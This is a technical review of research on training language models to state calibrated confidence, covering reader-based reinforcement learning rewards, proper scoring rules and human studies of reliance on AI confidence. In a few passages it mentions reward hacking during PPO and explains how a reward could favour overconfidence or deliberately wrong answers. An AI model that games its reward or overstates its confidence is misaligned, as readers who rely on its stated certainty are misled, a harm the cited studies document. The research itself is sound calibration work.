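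*ConfTuner* (2025) changes the loss instead of the labels. Cacioli describes its loss as modelled on the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. With a proper scoring rule, one right or wrong outcome per question can be enough for training.

### Can a model summarise its own answer distribution?

Describing all the answers a model might give is harder than stating one number. SaySelf, a 2024 method by Tianyang Xu and colleagues, attempted it. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, SaySelf samples many responses, has GPT-4 summarise how they vary, and trains the model to write such summaries itself. The SaySelf researchers also used a language model to judge the summaries. Kirchhof and colleagues tested the same kind of judge on pairs of summaries, one good and one missing some possibilities or details. It chose the good one 47% of the time, no better than chance.

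Their own measure, SelfReflect, gave the good summary the better score in 93% of such pairs. A judge model receives either the summary or 50 sampled answers, then predicts a missing word in a new answer from the original model. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the judge should assign the same probabilities to the possible words in both cases. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better.

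When 20 models were asked to summarise the possible answers, the summary rarely scored better than the model's ordinary single answer and often scored worse. For Qwen2.5 72B, the ordinary answer scored 0.091 (lower is better), a summary written directly scored 0.094, and one written after step-by-step reasoning scored 0.096. When the model first received ten of its own samples, its summary scored 0.085. It could summarise the samples about as well as people could, so its difficulty was in predicting what the samples would contain.

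The summaries written after reasoning expressed uncertainty too often. Qwen2.5 72B mentioned several possible answers on 85% of the questions where its samples disagreed, but also on two thirds of the questions where they agreed.

Kirchhof and colleagues then tried a method very close to summary distillation, finetuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries of its own samples. The model's score improved on the training questions but not on new questions from the same dataset, which suggests that it memorised the summaries. Yet Band and colleagues also used 10,000 summaries, and their model's calibration improved greatly on new trivia questions.

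The two results may be compatible because the tests are so different. A model can lower its ECE by learning roughly how confident to be about each kind of question. To improve its SelfReflect score, it must also name the alternatives that its own samples would contain, in the right proportions. The training differed too, since Band and colleagues finetuned a base model on summaries by Claude 2, while Qwen3 8B had already been post-trained and learned from its own summaries.

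SelfReflect also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, the ideal summary states that answer with certainty. Kirchhof and colleagues chose this design deliberately. They expect that as larger models fit their training data better, summaries faithful to a model's own uncertainty will also become better guides to the truth.

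## How can a reader's forecast become the reward?

Summary distillation teaches a model to report how often it gives an answer, but this frequency is a poor guide to the truth when most of the model's samples repeat the same mistake. In reinforcement learning, the reward can depend on whether the model was right. This is simple for a short answer with a stated confidence, but a paragraph with many claims has no single answer to grade.

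Band and colleagues instead score the forecast a reader makes from the paragraph. For example, after reading a clinical note, a doctor can give each possible diagnosis a probability, and a proper scoring rule can grade those probabilities against the true diagnosis.

### A definition that depends on the reader

The reader is a function f that takes a question x and a text z and returns f(x, z), a probability for each possible answer. Band and colleagues call a language model linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if its texts lead that reader to make calibrated forecasts.

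The definition is stronger or weaker depending on what "calibrated" means for f. Distribution calibration, the stronger version, applies to the whole forecast. Among the cases where the reader gives 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C, the answer should be A in 60% of them, B in 30% and C in 10%. Confidence calibration, the weaker version that ECE measures, applies only to the reader's top answer.

Whether a text is calibrated depends on how its reader interprets the hedges. If claims marked "probably" are right 75% of the time, the word is calibrated for a reader who takes it to mean 75% but not for one who takes it to mean 55%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a hedge as a spread of probabilities that readers may perceive, but its method rewrites finished responses without changing the model.

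Ideally the reward would be how well the reader's decisions turn out. But someone would have to trace each decision and its consequences back to a text, which is rarely possible. Band and colleagues reward the forecast instead, since calibrated forecasts carry some guarantees about the decisions people base on them. Their basic reward is the log score:

R = log f(x, z)_y

Here f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer, y.

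Suppose a model's best guesses are right on 60% of a group of questions that look alike to it. Because the log score is strictly proper, the model gets the highest average reward on those questions by leading the reader to assign each guess a 60% probability. The reward can therefore rise because the model gets better at answering the questions or because it conveys its uncertainty better.

### From a quiz question to a reward

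The training questions again come from TriviaQA. For each one, the procedure is:

1. As in summary distillation, a language model turns the question into an open request, such as one for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples.
2. The model in training writes the paragraph. It starts out as the model that summary distillation produced.
3. One reader model lists every answer to the original question that the paragraph offers.
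4. A second reader model uses the paragraph to give each of those answers a probability.
5. The reward is the log of the probability on the true answer, with some corrections.

After training, the model answered the barrel-of-apples request with 75% for *Treasure Island*, 15% for *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% for *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% for some other book. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so if a reader copies these numbers, the model's reward is log 0.75, or about −0.29. Because the log score has no lower limit, the researchers treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. The reward would therefore be about −9.21 if the paragraph gave *Treasure Island* no probability at all.

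The open request nearly reveals the question, so the model can tell which claim the reward will cover. The *Treasure Island* paragraph ends with a statement of certainty that generations of readers have loved the story, and that sentence doesn't directly affect the reward. If the rest of a paragraph is well calibrated, the calibration must either generalize from the rewarded claim or remain from summary distillation.

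### The surrogate reader

People are too slow and expensive to read every paragraph during training. Band and colleagues first replaced them with Claude 2.0, which they told to ignore its own knowledge of the answer. A reader who already knows the answer would forecast well after any paragraph, so the reward would depend very little on the text.

Even using Claude as the reader would have been expensive, because training ran for 1,500 PPO steps with 512 paragraphs each, or 768,000 paragraphs in total. Each paragraph would have needed one call to list the answers and more to give them probabilities. Instead, the researchers took 20,000 questions, had the summary-distilled model write a paragraph for each, and collected Claude's forecasts. They then trained two small models to imitate Claude. Together, these models form the surrogate reader.

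The first model, based on the 3-billion-parameter RedPajama, learned to write out Claude's list of answers. The second model started as a copy of the summary-distilled Llama 2 7B and learned to predict Claude's probability for a given answer. Its training examples covered every answer on Claude's list, plus the true answer even if the paragraph didn't mention it. Two models were needed because almost any string could be an answer, and no network can output a probability for every possible string. RedPajama was chosen for its small size, since all the models involved in PPO had to fit on one machine with eight GPUs.

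Band and colleagues argue that small models can do this because reading isn't fundamentally hard. This is convincing when a paragraph lists its candidates with percentages, since the reader only has to copy them, but less so for phrases like "fairly sure" or for paragraphs unlike the 20,000 that the surrogate learned from. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so the surrogate may misread more of its paragraphs as training continues.

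To guard against this, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 20 steps and picked the five with the highest surrogate rewards. Claude then read paragraphs by each of the five, and the researchers chose the one with the lowest ECE as the final model. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning lowered the ECE from 0.166 to 0.108.

### The full reward

The second reader model judges each answer separately, so its probabilities need not sum to 1. With the log score alone, the model would do best by getting the reader to give 100% to every candidate, because log 1 = 0 is the highest possible score whichever candidate is true. The full reward therefore has a penalty:

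R = log f(y) − λ|1 − Σf| + C

Σf is the sum of the reader's probabilities over the listed answers, and λ and C are both 5. If the probabilities sum to 1.1, the model loses 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Band and colleagues prove that this rule is strictly proper for any λ above 1. Suppose the true probabilities are p and the reader's are q, which sum to Z. The expected reward that the model loses because the reader reports q instead of p is

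Σ p log(p/q) + λ|1 − Z| ≥ −log Z + λ|1 − Z|.

The inequality is the standard log-sum inequality. If Z is below 1, both terms on the right are positive. If Z is above 1, log Z is smaller than Z − 1, so the penalty outweighs anything gained by inflating the probabilities. If Z is 1, the penalty vanishes and leaves the ordinary log score, which is strictly proper. The loss is therefore positive unless q = p. A small λ would not be enough, because with λ = 0.5, doubling every probability (if none is above 50%) would raise the log score by log 2 = 0.69 and add a penalty of only 0.5.

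The proof assumes that the forecast can cover every possible answer, but the surrogate assigns probability only to answers on its list. Suppose a model's evidence supports 60% for X, 20% for Y and 20% for something it can't name. If it writes that, the probabilities of the named answers sum to 0.8, and its expected reward before adding C is −3.47. If it writes 75% for X and 25% for Y, the expected reward rises to −2.29. Even if the reader lists "something else" as a candidate, which removes the penalty, the expected reward for the accurate version is only −2.47. The reward therefore favours some overconfidence whenever the model can't name all the plausible answers. The trained model didn't become as overconfident as this reward favours, since its *Treasure Island* paragraph kept 5% for another book.

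Adding a constant C = 5 to the reward raises it from −0.29 to 4.71 when the reader gives the true answer a 75% probability, and from −9.21 to −4.21 when the reader gives it 0%. The constant can't change which forecast scores best, but Band and colleagues report that it reduced reward hacking during PPO.

They also subtract a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point:

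β log(π(z | q) / π₀(z | q)), with β = 0.1.

Here q is the request, whereas above it was the reader's probabilities. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the summary-distilled model. Raising the true answer's probability from 25% to 75% gains 1.10 points. The penalty would cancel that gain if the paragraph became about 59,000 times as probable under π as under π₀. In a paragraph of 200 tokens, that means making each token only about 6% more probable on average. The penalty should help keep the paragraphs close to the kind that the surrogate learned to read.

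### Scoring each sentence instead

Another way to handle long text is to have the model attach a number to every sentence and check the sentences one by one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with web pages or Wikipedia and gives it a factuality score. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each sentence contributes

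f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c),

where f is now the factuality score and c is the stated confidence. This is the log score again, extended to sentences that are partly true. The main reward is a rescaled average over the sentences.

Zhang and colleagues' method scores every sentence, whereas Band and colleagues test each paragraph with a single question. But it needs reference documents on each topic and a fact-checker that can use them. Calling GPT-4o throughout GRPO training would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues used a copy of the model itself as the checker and used GPT-4o only for the final tests. The formula gives a false sentence marked 0 the same score as a true one marked 10, so they added smaller rewards for qualities such as informativeness.

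On biographies, Llama's ECE was 0.261 after supervised finetuning alone and 0.111 after GRPO. On topics taken from real chatbot conversations, ECE alone would have been misleading. The untrained model's ECE was 0.060, slightly better than the 0.082 after GRPO, but its confidence barely tracked which sentences were true. The rank correlation between confidence and factuality rose from 0.09 before training to 0.63 after.

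Zhang and colleagues left linguistic calibration out of their comparison because they thought confidence expressed in prose was unsuited to automated measurement. A language model can read the prose and assign numbers to that confidence, as Claude did for Band and colleagues, but the results then depend on the model's interpretation. Putting a number after each sentence avoids this problem, but it can't correct the impression a confident tone gives.

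### Training on whether a listener accepts the answer

Tone was the main concern of another 2024 method. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had Mistral 7B write ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second copy of the model, the listener, gave the probability that it would accept each response, and anything above the median of 0.66 counted as acceptance. The researchers then ranked the outcomes:

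- best, and equally good: a right answer accepted or a wrong answer rejected
- next: a right answer rejected
- worst: a wrong answer accepted

This ranking produced about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses, which they used for direct preference optimisation.

They told the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it had trouble, especially when speaker and listener were the same model. So they removed the answer from each response before the listener saw it, which left the listener to judge mainly by how confident the response sounded. Band and colleagues couldn't do this because their reader, Claude, has to find the answers in the text. They only instructed it to ignore its own knowledge, so some of that knowledge may have affected its forecasts.

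The listener can respond to cues that a percentage doesn't capture. Untrained models sometimes supported wrong answers with invented memories, such as having seen the film in a cinema. After training, the model hedged more and declined to answer more often when it was likely to be wrong, and it gave more detail when it was right.

However, the method doesn't use a proper scoring rule. Acceptance at 0.67 counts the same as acceptance at 0.99, so the model has no direct incentive to make the listener's probability match its own accuracy. The results with Mistral 7B fit this. AUROC, which measures how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, rose sharply from 0.54 to 0.74, while ECE fell only from 0.15 to 0.12.

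Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the model's responses on five people, leaving out questions whose answers those people already knew. Out of nearly 80 responses from each version of the model, the five people accepted 32 wrong answers before training and 17 after it, a drop of 47%. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. Some of the improvement probably came from responses that gave no answer. On 1,000 test questions, the share of such responses rose from 1% to 25%, even though every training example included an answer.

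### Later uses of a reader

Two papers from 2025 use a similar reward for different purposes. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write summaries from which a listener model can answer questions. The reward is the word overlap between the listener's answer and the right one, and it involves no probabilities. The listener's parameters stay fixed so that the two models can't develop a private code. Band and colleagues' surrogate also stays fixed during PPO.

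In *RLP* (2025), the reader is the model itself. It writes a short thought before predicting the next token of a text, and the reward is

log p(next token | text, thought) − log p̄(next token | text),

where p̄ comes from a version of the model that predicts without the thought. The average reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces the prediction loss. This is again the log score of a forecast made after reading, measured against a forecast made without it.

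Readers can also help evaluate a model without supplying its reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents that search for evidence and then forecast events. To measure how much of the agents' improvement comes from better searching, it gives the evidence from the trained and untrained agents to the same readers, who can't search for themselves. Any difference between the readers' forecasts from the two sets of evidence then reflects the evidence itself.

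*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) rewards a response with a judge model's probability that it is correct, without consulting an answer key. A wrong answer therefore gets the same reward as an equally convincing right one, whereas under Band and colleagues' reward the model loses about nine points for making the reader certain of a wrong answer. The method is only as good as the judge's calibration, and the judge must stay calibrated as the model learns what it finds convincing.

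### A surrogate that learns from people

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to decision-based reinforcement learning, though it doesn't cite that work. It describes a model trained to help people judge whether a short text was written by a person or by AI. The model gives a few bullet points on what to look for, without a verdict.

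The researchers trained their surrogate on people's decisions. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts, each shown with an explanation. The surrogate consists of five small networks that take the internal activity of the model Qwen 3.6 as input and predict how likely a person is to say "AI". The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen 3.6 27B to write explanations. The reward was the log of the predicted probability of a correct decision, with a KL penalty and a small penalty for length.

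Given two explanations of the same text, the surrogate picked the one that had led to more correct decisions only 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The training still improved people's accuracy. In a randomised experiment with 1,277 people, estimated accuracy was 50.2% with no explanation, 51.2% with the untrained model's explanations and 63.8% with the trained model's. On a second task, identifying the party of a speaker in the US Congress, accuracy was 61.7% with the trained model's explanations and 51.2% with explanations from a model prompted with examples.

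Shu and colleagues also repeated the training with decisions by Qwen, prompted to act as a human participant. People who read the resulting explanations were right 55.2% of the time, well short of 63.8%, probably because Qwen was a poor stand-in for people. With the original explanations, Qwen was right 76.4% of the time and people 51.3%, probably because Qwen could already recognise AI text. A surrogate that imitates Qwen therefore learns what works for a reader who needs little help. Claude could be a similarly poor stand-in for people reading about trivia, but the risk is smaller there because the reader mainly copies percentages from a paragraph.

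The log reward is also less suitable here than for forecasts. Suppose the model can tell only that a text has a 60% chance of being by AI. The average log reward is highest if 60% of people say "AI" after reading the explanation, which makes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of their decisions correct. If the explanation led everyone to say "AI", 60% of decisions would be correct. Shu and colleagues leave a comparison with directly rewarding accuracy to future work.

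## Do people who read the trained model forecast and decide better?

Decision-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the forecasts its readers make, on the assumption that calibrated forecasts lead to good decisions. A theorem supports part of that assumption. Band and colleagues also tested the forecasts, mostly with Claude as the reader, but didn't measure real decisions. Later experiments with people suggest that stated confidence changes what readers do without reliably improving their decisions.

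### What calibration guarantees to a decision-maker

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider someone who must act on forecasts from an outside source. The person loses ℓ(a, y) by taking action a when the outcome is y. A decision rule δ turns each forecast f into an action. The obvious rule treats f as the true probabilities and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

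They call forecasts decision calibrated, for a given set of loss functions and decision rules, if

E[ℓ(δ(f), ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(f), y)]

for every loss and rule in the set. Here ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast and y is the real one. The left side is the average loss that the person can work out in advance, and the right side is the average loss that the person actually suffers.

This gives the decision-maker two guarantees. They can estimate their loss correctly before any outcomes are known, and no other rule in the set does better than the obvious one. The obvious rule has the lowest expected loss by construction, and expected loss equals real loss for every rule in the set, so it also has the lowest real loss.

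The size of the set depends on the kind of calibration.

| Kind of calibration | What has to match reality | Decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the top answer | Give the top answer or abstain |
| Classwise | The probability of each answer, taken separately | Accept, reject or defer on one particular answer |
| Distribution | The whole forecast | Any decision based on the forecast |

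In the answer-or-abstain case, suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0 for a right answer. Answering with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is below 0.3 when p is above 70%. So the person should answer above 70% and abstain below it.

Suppose a model's top answer is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, and its reader knows which are which. The reader answers the first half, losing 0.2 per question on average, and abstains on the second, losing 0.3, for an overall average of 0.25. If the model expressed certainty on every question, the reader would answer them all, expecting to lose nothing but losing 0.35 on average. If it gave 65% every time, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but the reader would always abstain and lose 0.30. The guarantee makes 70% the best threshold for the forecasts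 the reader has, but it doesn't ensure that those forecasts are sharp enough to be useful.

No real model is perfectly calibrated, but in this kind of decision the ECE limits the extra loss this can cause. When the reader answers, the average loss differs from the expected loss by the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is the average size of that gap over all questions. So, ignoring binning effects, the reader's actual average loss can exceed the expected loss by at most the ECE. Replacing the 70% threshold with any other would also reduce the average loss by at most the ECE.

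Many decisions depend on more than the probability of the most likely answer. Suppose a doctor's top diagnosis is right 60% of the time, as forecast, but the forecast gives a dangerous second condition 5% when its true frequency is 20%. Testing for that condition carries a loss of 1, and missing it carries a loss of 10. The doctor skips the test because the expected loss from skipping it appears to be 0.5, but the actual average loss is 2. The forecast can still be perfectly confidence calibrated, because confidence calibration only concerns the probability of the top diagnosis.

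Distribution calibration would prevent this mistake, but it is very hard to achieve. Zhao and colleagues note that the data needed to check it can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers. They also warn that their guarantees hold on average over many cases, not for any individual decision.

Band and colleagues' log score would produce distribution calibration if training maximised it completely. They acknowledge that when training falls short of that maximum, a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee even the weaker kinds of calibration, although it usually improves them in practice. They measured only expected calibration error (ECE), so their results apply mainly to decisions about whether to answer or abstain.

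### The 2024 results

The main baseline was a Llama 2 7B model trained on the same TriviaQA questions by reinforcement learning for factuality. Its reward depended on whether its paragraph gave the right answer, and the training did not teach it to express confidence. In the table, "distilled" is the summary-distilled model before decision-based reinforcement learning, and "reader-based" is the final model after it. Claude was the reader in every row except the last.

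| Test | Accuracy, factuality | Accuracy, reader-based | ECE, factuality | ECE, distilled | ECE, reader-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| SciQ | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |
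| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |

The reader-based model had the lowest ECE in every row, without losing accuracy. With a single paragraph, it also did slightly better than fresh summaries of eight samples on TriviaQA (0.108 against 0.112) and clearly better on SciQ (0.213 against 0.295). We would hope for this result from a reward that depends on the truth rather than on agreement between samples.

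Calibration got much worse as the subject moved away from trivia. ECE on Jeopardy, another general-knowledge dataset, was no higher than on TriviaQA, but it was about twice as high on SciQ's science exam questions and three times as high on BioASQ's biomedical questions.

The model apparently didn't become less confident on subjects where it was less accurate. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was between 73% and 78% on the five tests that Claude read, while its accuracy ranged from 39% to 66%. So it seems to have learned a level of confidence suited to trivia and kept about the same level on other subjects. In one BioASQ paragraph, it gave 70% to a wrong answer, 20% to another wrong answer and 10% to the right one.

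Good calibration also doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. GPT-4, with no instruction to express uncertainty, got 78% of a sample of TriviaQA questions right and had an ECE of 0.220. Someone who gave GPT-4's answer every time would lose 0.22 on average in the example above. To do as well with the reader-based Llama model, the person would have to abstain on more than half of its wrong answers without abstaining on any right ones. Asking GPT-4 to indicate its uncertainty only lowered its ECE to 0.212.

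### Biographies and vaguer claims

The biography test is the most demanding because it checks confidence throughout a text rather than on one expected question. Each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, a task it hadn't trained on. Claude split the paragraphs into claims, discarded subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. To measure confidence, it took stated percentages as written and converted verbal hedges using a list from a 1990 study of how people interpret them, in which "likely" means 75% and "doubtful" 10%.

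The reader-based model was seven points more accurate than the factuality model, which is surprising because only the factuality model was trained purely for accuracy. The summary-distilled model also beat the factuality model, by nearly five points. Band and colleagues attribute the distilled model's lead to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right and count as much as precise ones. For example, the factuality model wrote that the racing car designer Rory Byrne joined Williams in 1981. The reader-based model gave a 50% chance that he had designed cars "for teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus". A reader who wants to know which team Byrne worked for and when learns less from the second version, even if more of it is true.

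### Limits of the comparison

Much of the gap between the factuality model and the reader-based model arises because Band and colleagues scored every answer without a stated confidence as 100% certain. Any model that hedged sensibly would have beaten the factuality model. A reader who assigned 63%, the factuality model's overall accuracy, to every TriviaQA answer would have had an ECE near zero. But the reader-based model's confidences varied widely and tracked accuracy on TriviaQA, so its low ECE there didn't come from assigning the same average to every answer.

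The distilled model is a fairer comparison because it also states its confidence. Compared with that model, reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on TriviaQA by nearly as much with human readers (0.047) as with Claude (0.058). The human result is less certain because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

The human readers saw the true answer along with the question and the paragraph, so they weren't forecasting in the ordinary sense. They reported the highest probability that the paragraph supported and whether the answer it supported was right. Band and colleagues told them to read the text literally and ignore what they already knew. This tests whether people can extract a confidence level from the text, but not whether they would believe it.

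The selection of readers also favoured agreement. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test, and the researchers kept the best 15 from a second. Both tests used deliberately unambiguous examples. The researchers later dropped five more readers, and removed their labels, because their agreement with Claude had fallen sharply. The close match between the human and Claude results is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Even among the remaining labels, people's confidence in the reader-based paragraphs had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's. In a small sample that two people read, the correlation between them was 0.89.

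### Do people believe the stated confidence?

People respond to the confidence a model states, even when it is badly wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people yes-or-no reasoning problems and asked how likely their answers were to be right. Participants were right 66% of the time and expected to be right 70%. Some then saw a language model's answer, others saw the answer with the model's confidence, and all could revise their own.

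Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by roughly six or seven percentage points, and also seeing its confidence brought no significant further gain. But people's overconfidence rose by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they saw both. It rose most among people who had been unsure, by 14.1 points when they saw both.

The models in this experiment overestimated their accuracy by at least 20%. Even answers with 80% to 90% confidence counted as low-confidence, and these made people surer without making them more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that uncalibrated numbers can do harm, but not whether calibrated ones would help. Sun and colleagues also show in a theoretical model that the harm from extra overconfidence can outweigh the benefit of extra accuracy when people decide how much to invest based on their chance of success, because overconfident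 people invest too much.

There is some evidence that better wording helps readers judge a model's accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) examined whether matching a model's text to its internal confidence would improve that judgment. UC Irvine (2025), where the study's lead author works, reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are, but that changing the explanations can help them gauge uncertainty and tell true answers from false ones.

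The best wording depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw a trivia question and the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. This is close to the answer-or-abstain choice. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English.

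Models hedge more in Japanese, but the estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer was still higher in Japanese (11.7%) than in English (7.5%). Rathi and colleagues calculated this risk by multiplying the rate at which people relied on strong wording by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong on a separate test. The figures are rough because the calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Still, they suggest that a model trained with an English-speaking reader could mislead people in another language even if its hedges translate exactly.

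### Does it improve their decisions?

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured people's decisions directly. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw uncertainty shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word based on its token probability. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

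None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy. Accuracy was 65.7% with no uncertainty shown, 61.7% with a single score, 64.6% with a score for each step and 64.8% with shaded words, and these differences could be due to chance. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, 73% of the time compared with 67%. Token probabilities partly measure uncertainty about wording, so they may be a poor guide to which medical claims need checking.

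When people saw a score for each step, the share of questions on which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. They searched on 34% of the questions that the model got wrong but only 16% of those it got right, whereas the group with no uncertainty display showed no significant difference. So the step scores may have helped people check less overall while focusing on the model's wrong answers. The researchers didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, and they suggest that overconfident estimates may be one reason accuracy didn't improve.

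People who saw no display accepted 82% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. They were already using their own judgment and research to discount the model's claims, which also casts doubt on scoring plain answers as 100% certain.

That judgment also creates a problem for the theory, because Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers only rules that depend on the forecast alone, and a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis has also seen the patient. Suppose a model's 70% diagnoses are right 70% of the time overall, but 85% of the time when the doctor finds them plausible and 40% of the time when the doctor doubts them. The model is calibrated, but its 70% is too low when the doctor finds the diagnosis plausible and too high when the doctor doubts it. Zhao and colleagues point out that protecting such decisions requires other tools, such as multicalibration, or calibration within each of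 many groups of cases.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this idea with 703 people playing an online card game, varying how well the AI's confidence was aligned with the players' own. Roughly, the two are aligned if an outcome becomes more likely as both the AI and the player become more confident of it. Players did better when alignment was higher. Calibrating the AI's confidence at each level of the players' confidence improved both alignment and results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment can make it easier to learn the best way to combine the two confidences.

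Without help, people don't necessarily combine a model's forecasts with their own judgment well. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), talking to a language model raised the average probability that participants gave to its guess from 0.53 to 0.81. Their final accuracy was 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always adopting the guess. Information about a model's reliability may not fix this. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), such information made some of people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy more realistic but hardly changed how they responded to its recommendations.

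A reader's own confidence may also stop being independent evidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in themselves drifted towards the AI's confidence, and the shift could persist after the AI was removed. The drift was smaller when people learned straight away whether each decision had been right.

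## How can a model learn to answer and to state its confidence together?

When a model gives one short answer and one number, the reward can grade both directly, without a reader.

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and states the probability that it is right. The reward is

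R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. This is the correctness-only reward minus the Brier penalty. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. At 10% confidence a wrong answer earns −0.01, so a bad guess costs little if the model labels it as one.

### Why the likeliest answer earns the most

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so its expected reward is

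p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 30%, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

The Brier penalty alone wouldn't encourage correct answers, since a model can avoid it completely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence q. For the Brier score, that difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For the log score,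 the difference has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can earn a higher expected reward than the model's best answer.

The formula also implies a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average RLCR reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a correctness-only reward, each of these improvements adds 0.10.

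### Results on HotpotQA and other tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two required paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The main test questions included both required paragraphs.

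They compared RLCR with correctness-only training, and with an alternative that needs more compute, in which a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B learns to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers are right. The other tasks in the table are six sets of questions on trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Brier, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
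|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only with classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its ECE equals its error rate. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tasks it more than halved the error, to an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, which is still large.

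Much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from learning the right average level of confidence. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always gives 62.1% as its confidence has a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. RLCR's confidence also helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only model.

The classifier did almost as well on HotpotQA, but it requires running two large models. A linear probe on the correctness-only model's activations had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on the other tasks, so it generalized poorly.

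Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR also lowered ECE on HotpotQA for two other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Their Brier scores there were 0.24 and 0.28, neither better than the roughly 0.24 each would have scored by always stating its own average accuracy. On the other tasks, Qwen3-8B had a much better Brier score of 0.17.

### Mathematics and the warm-up

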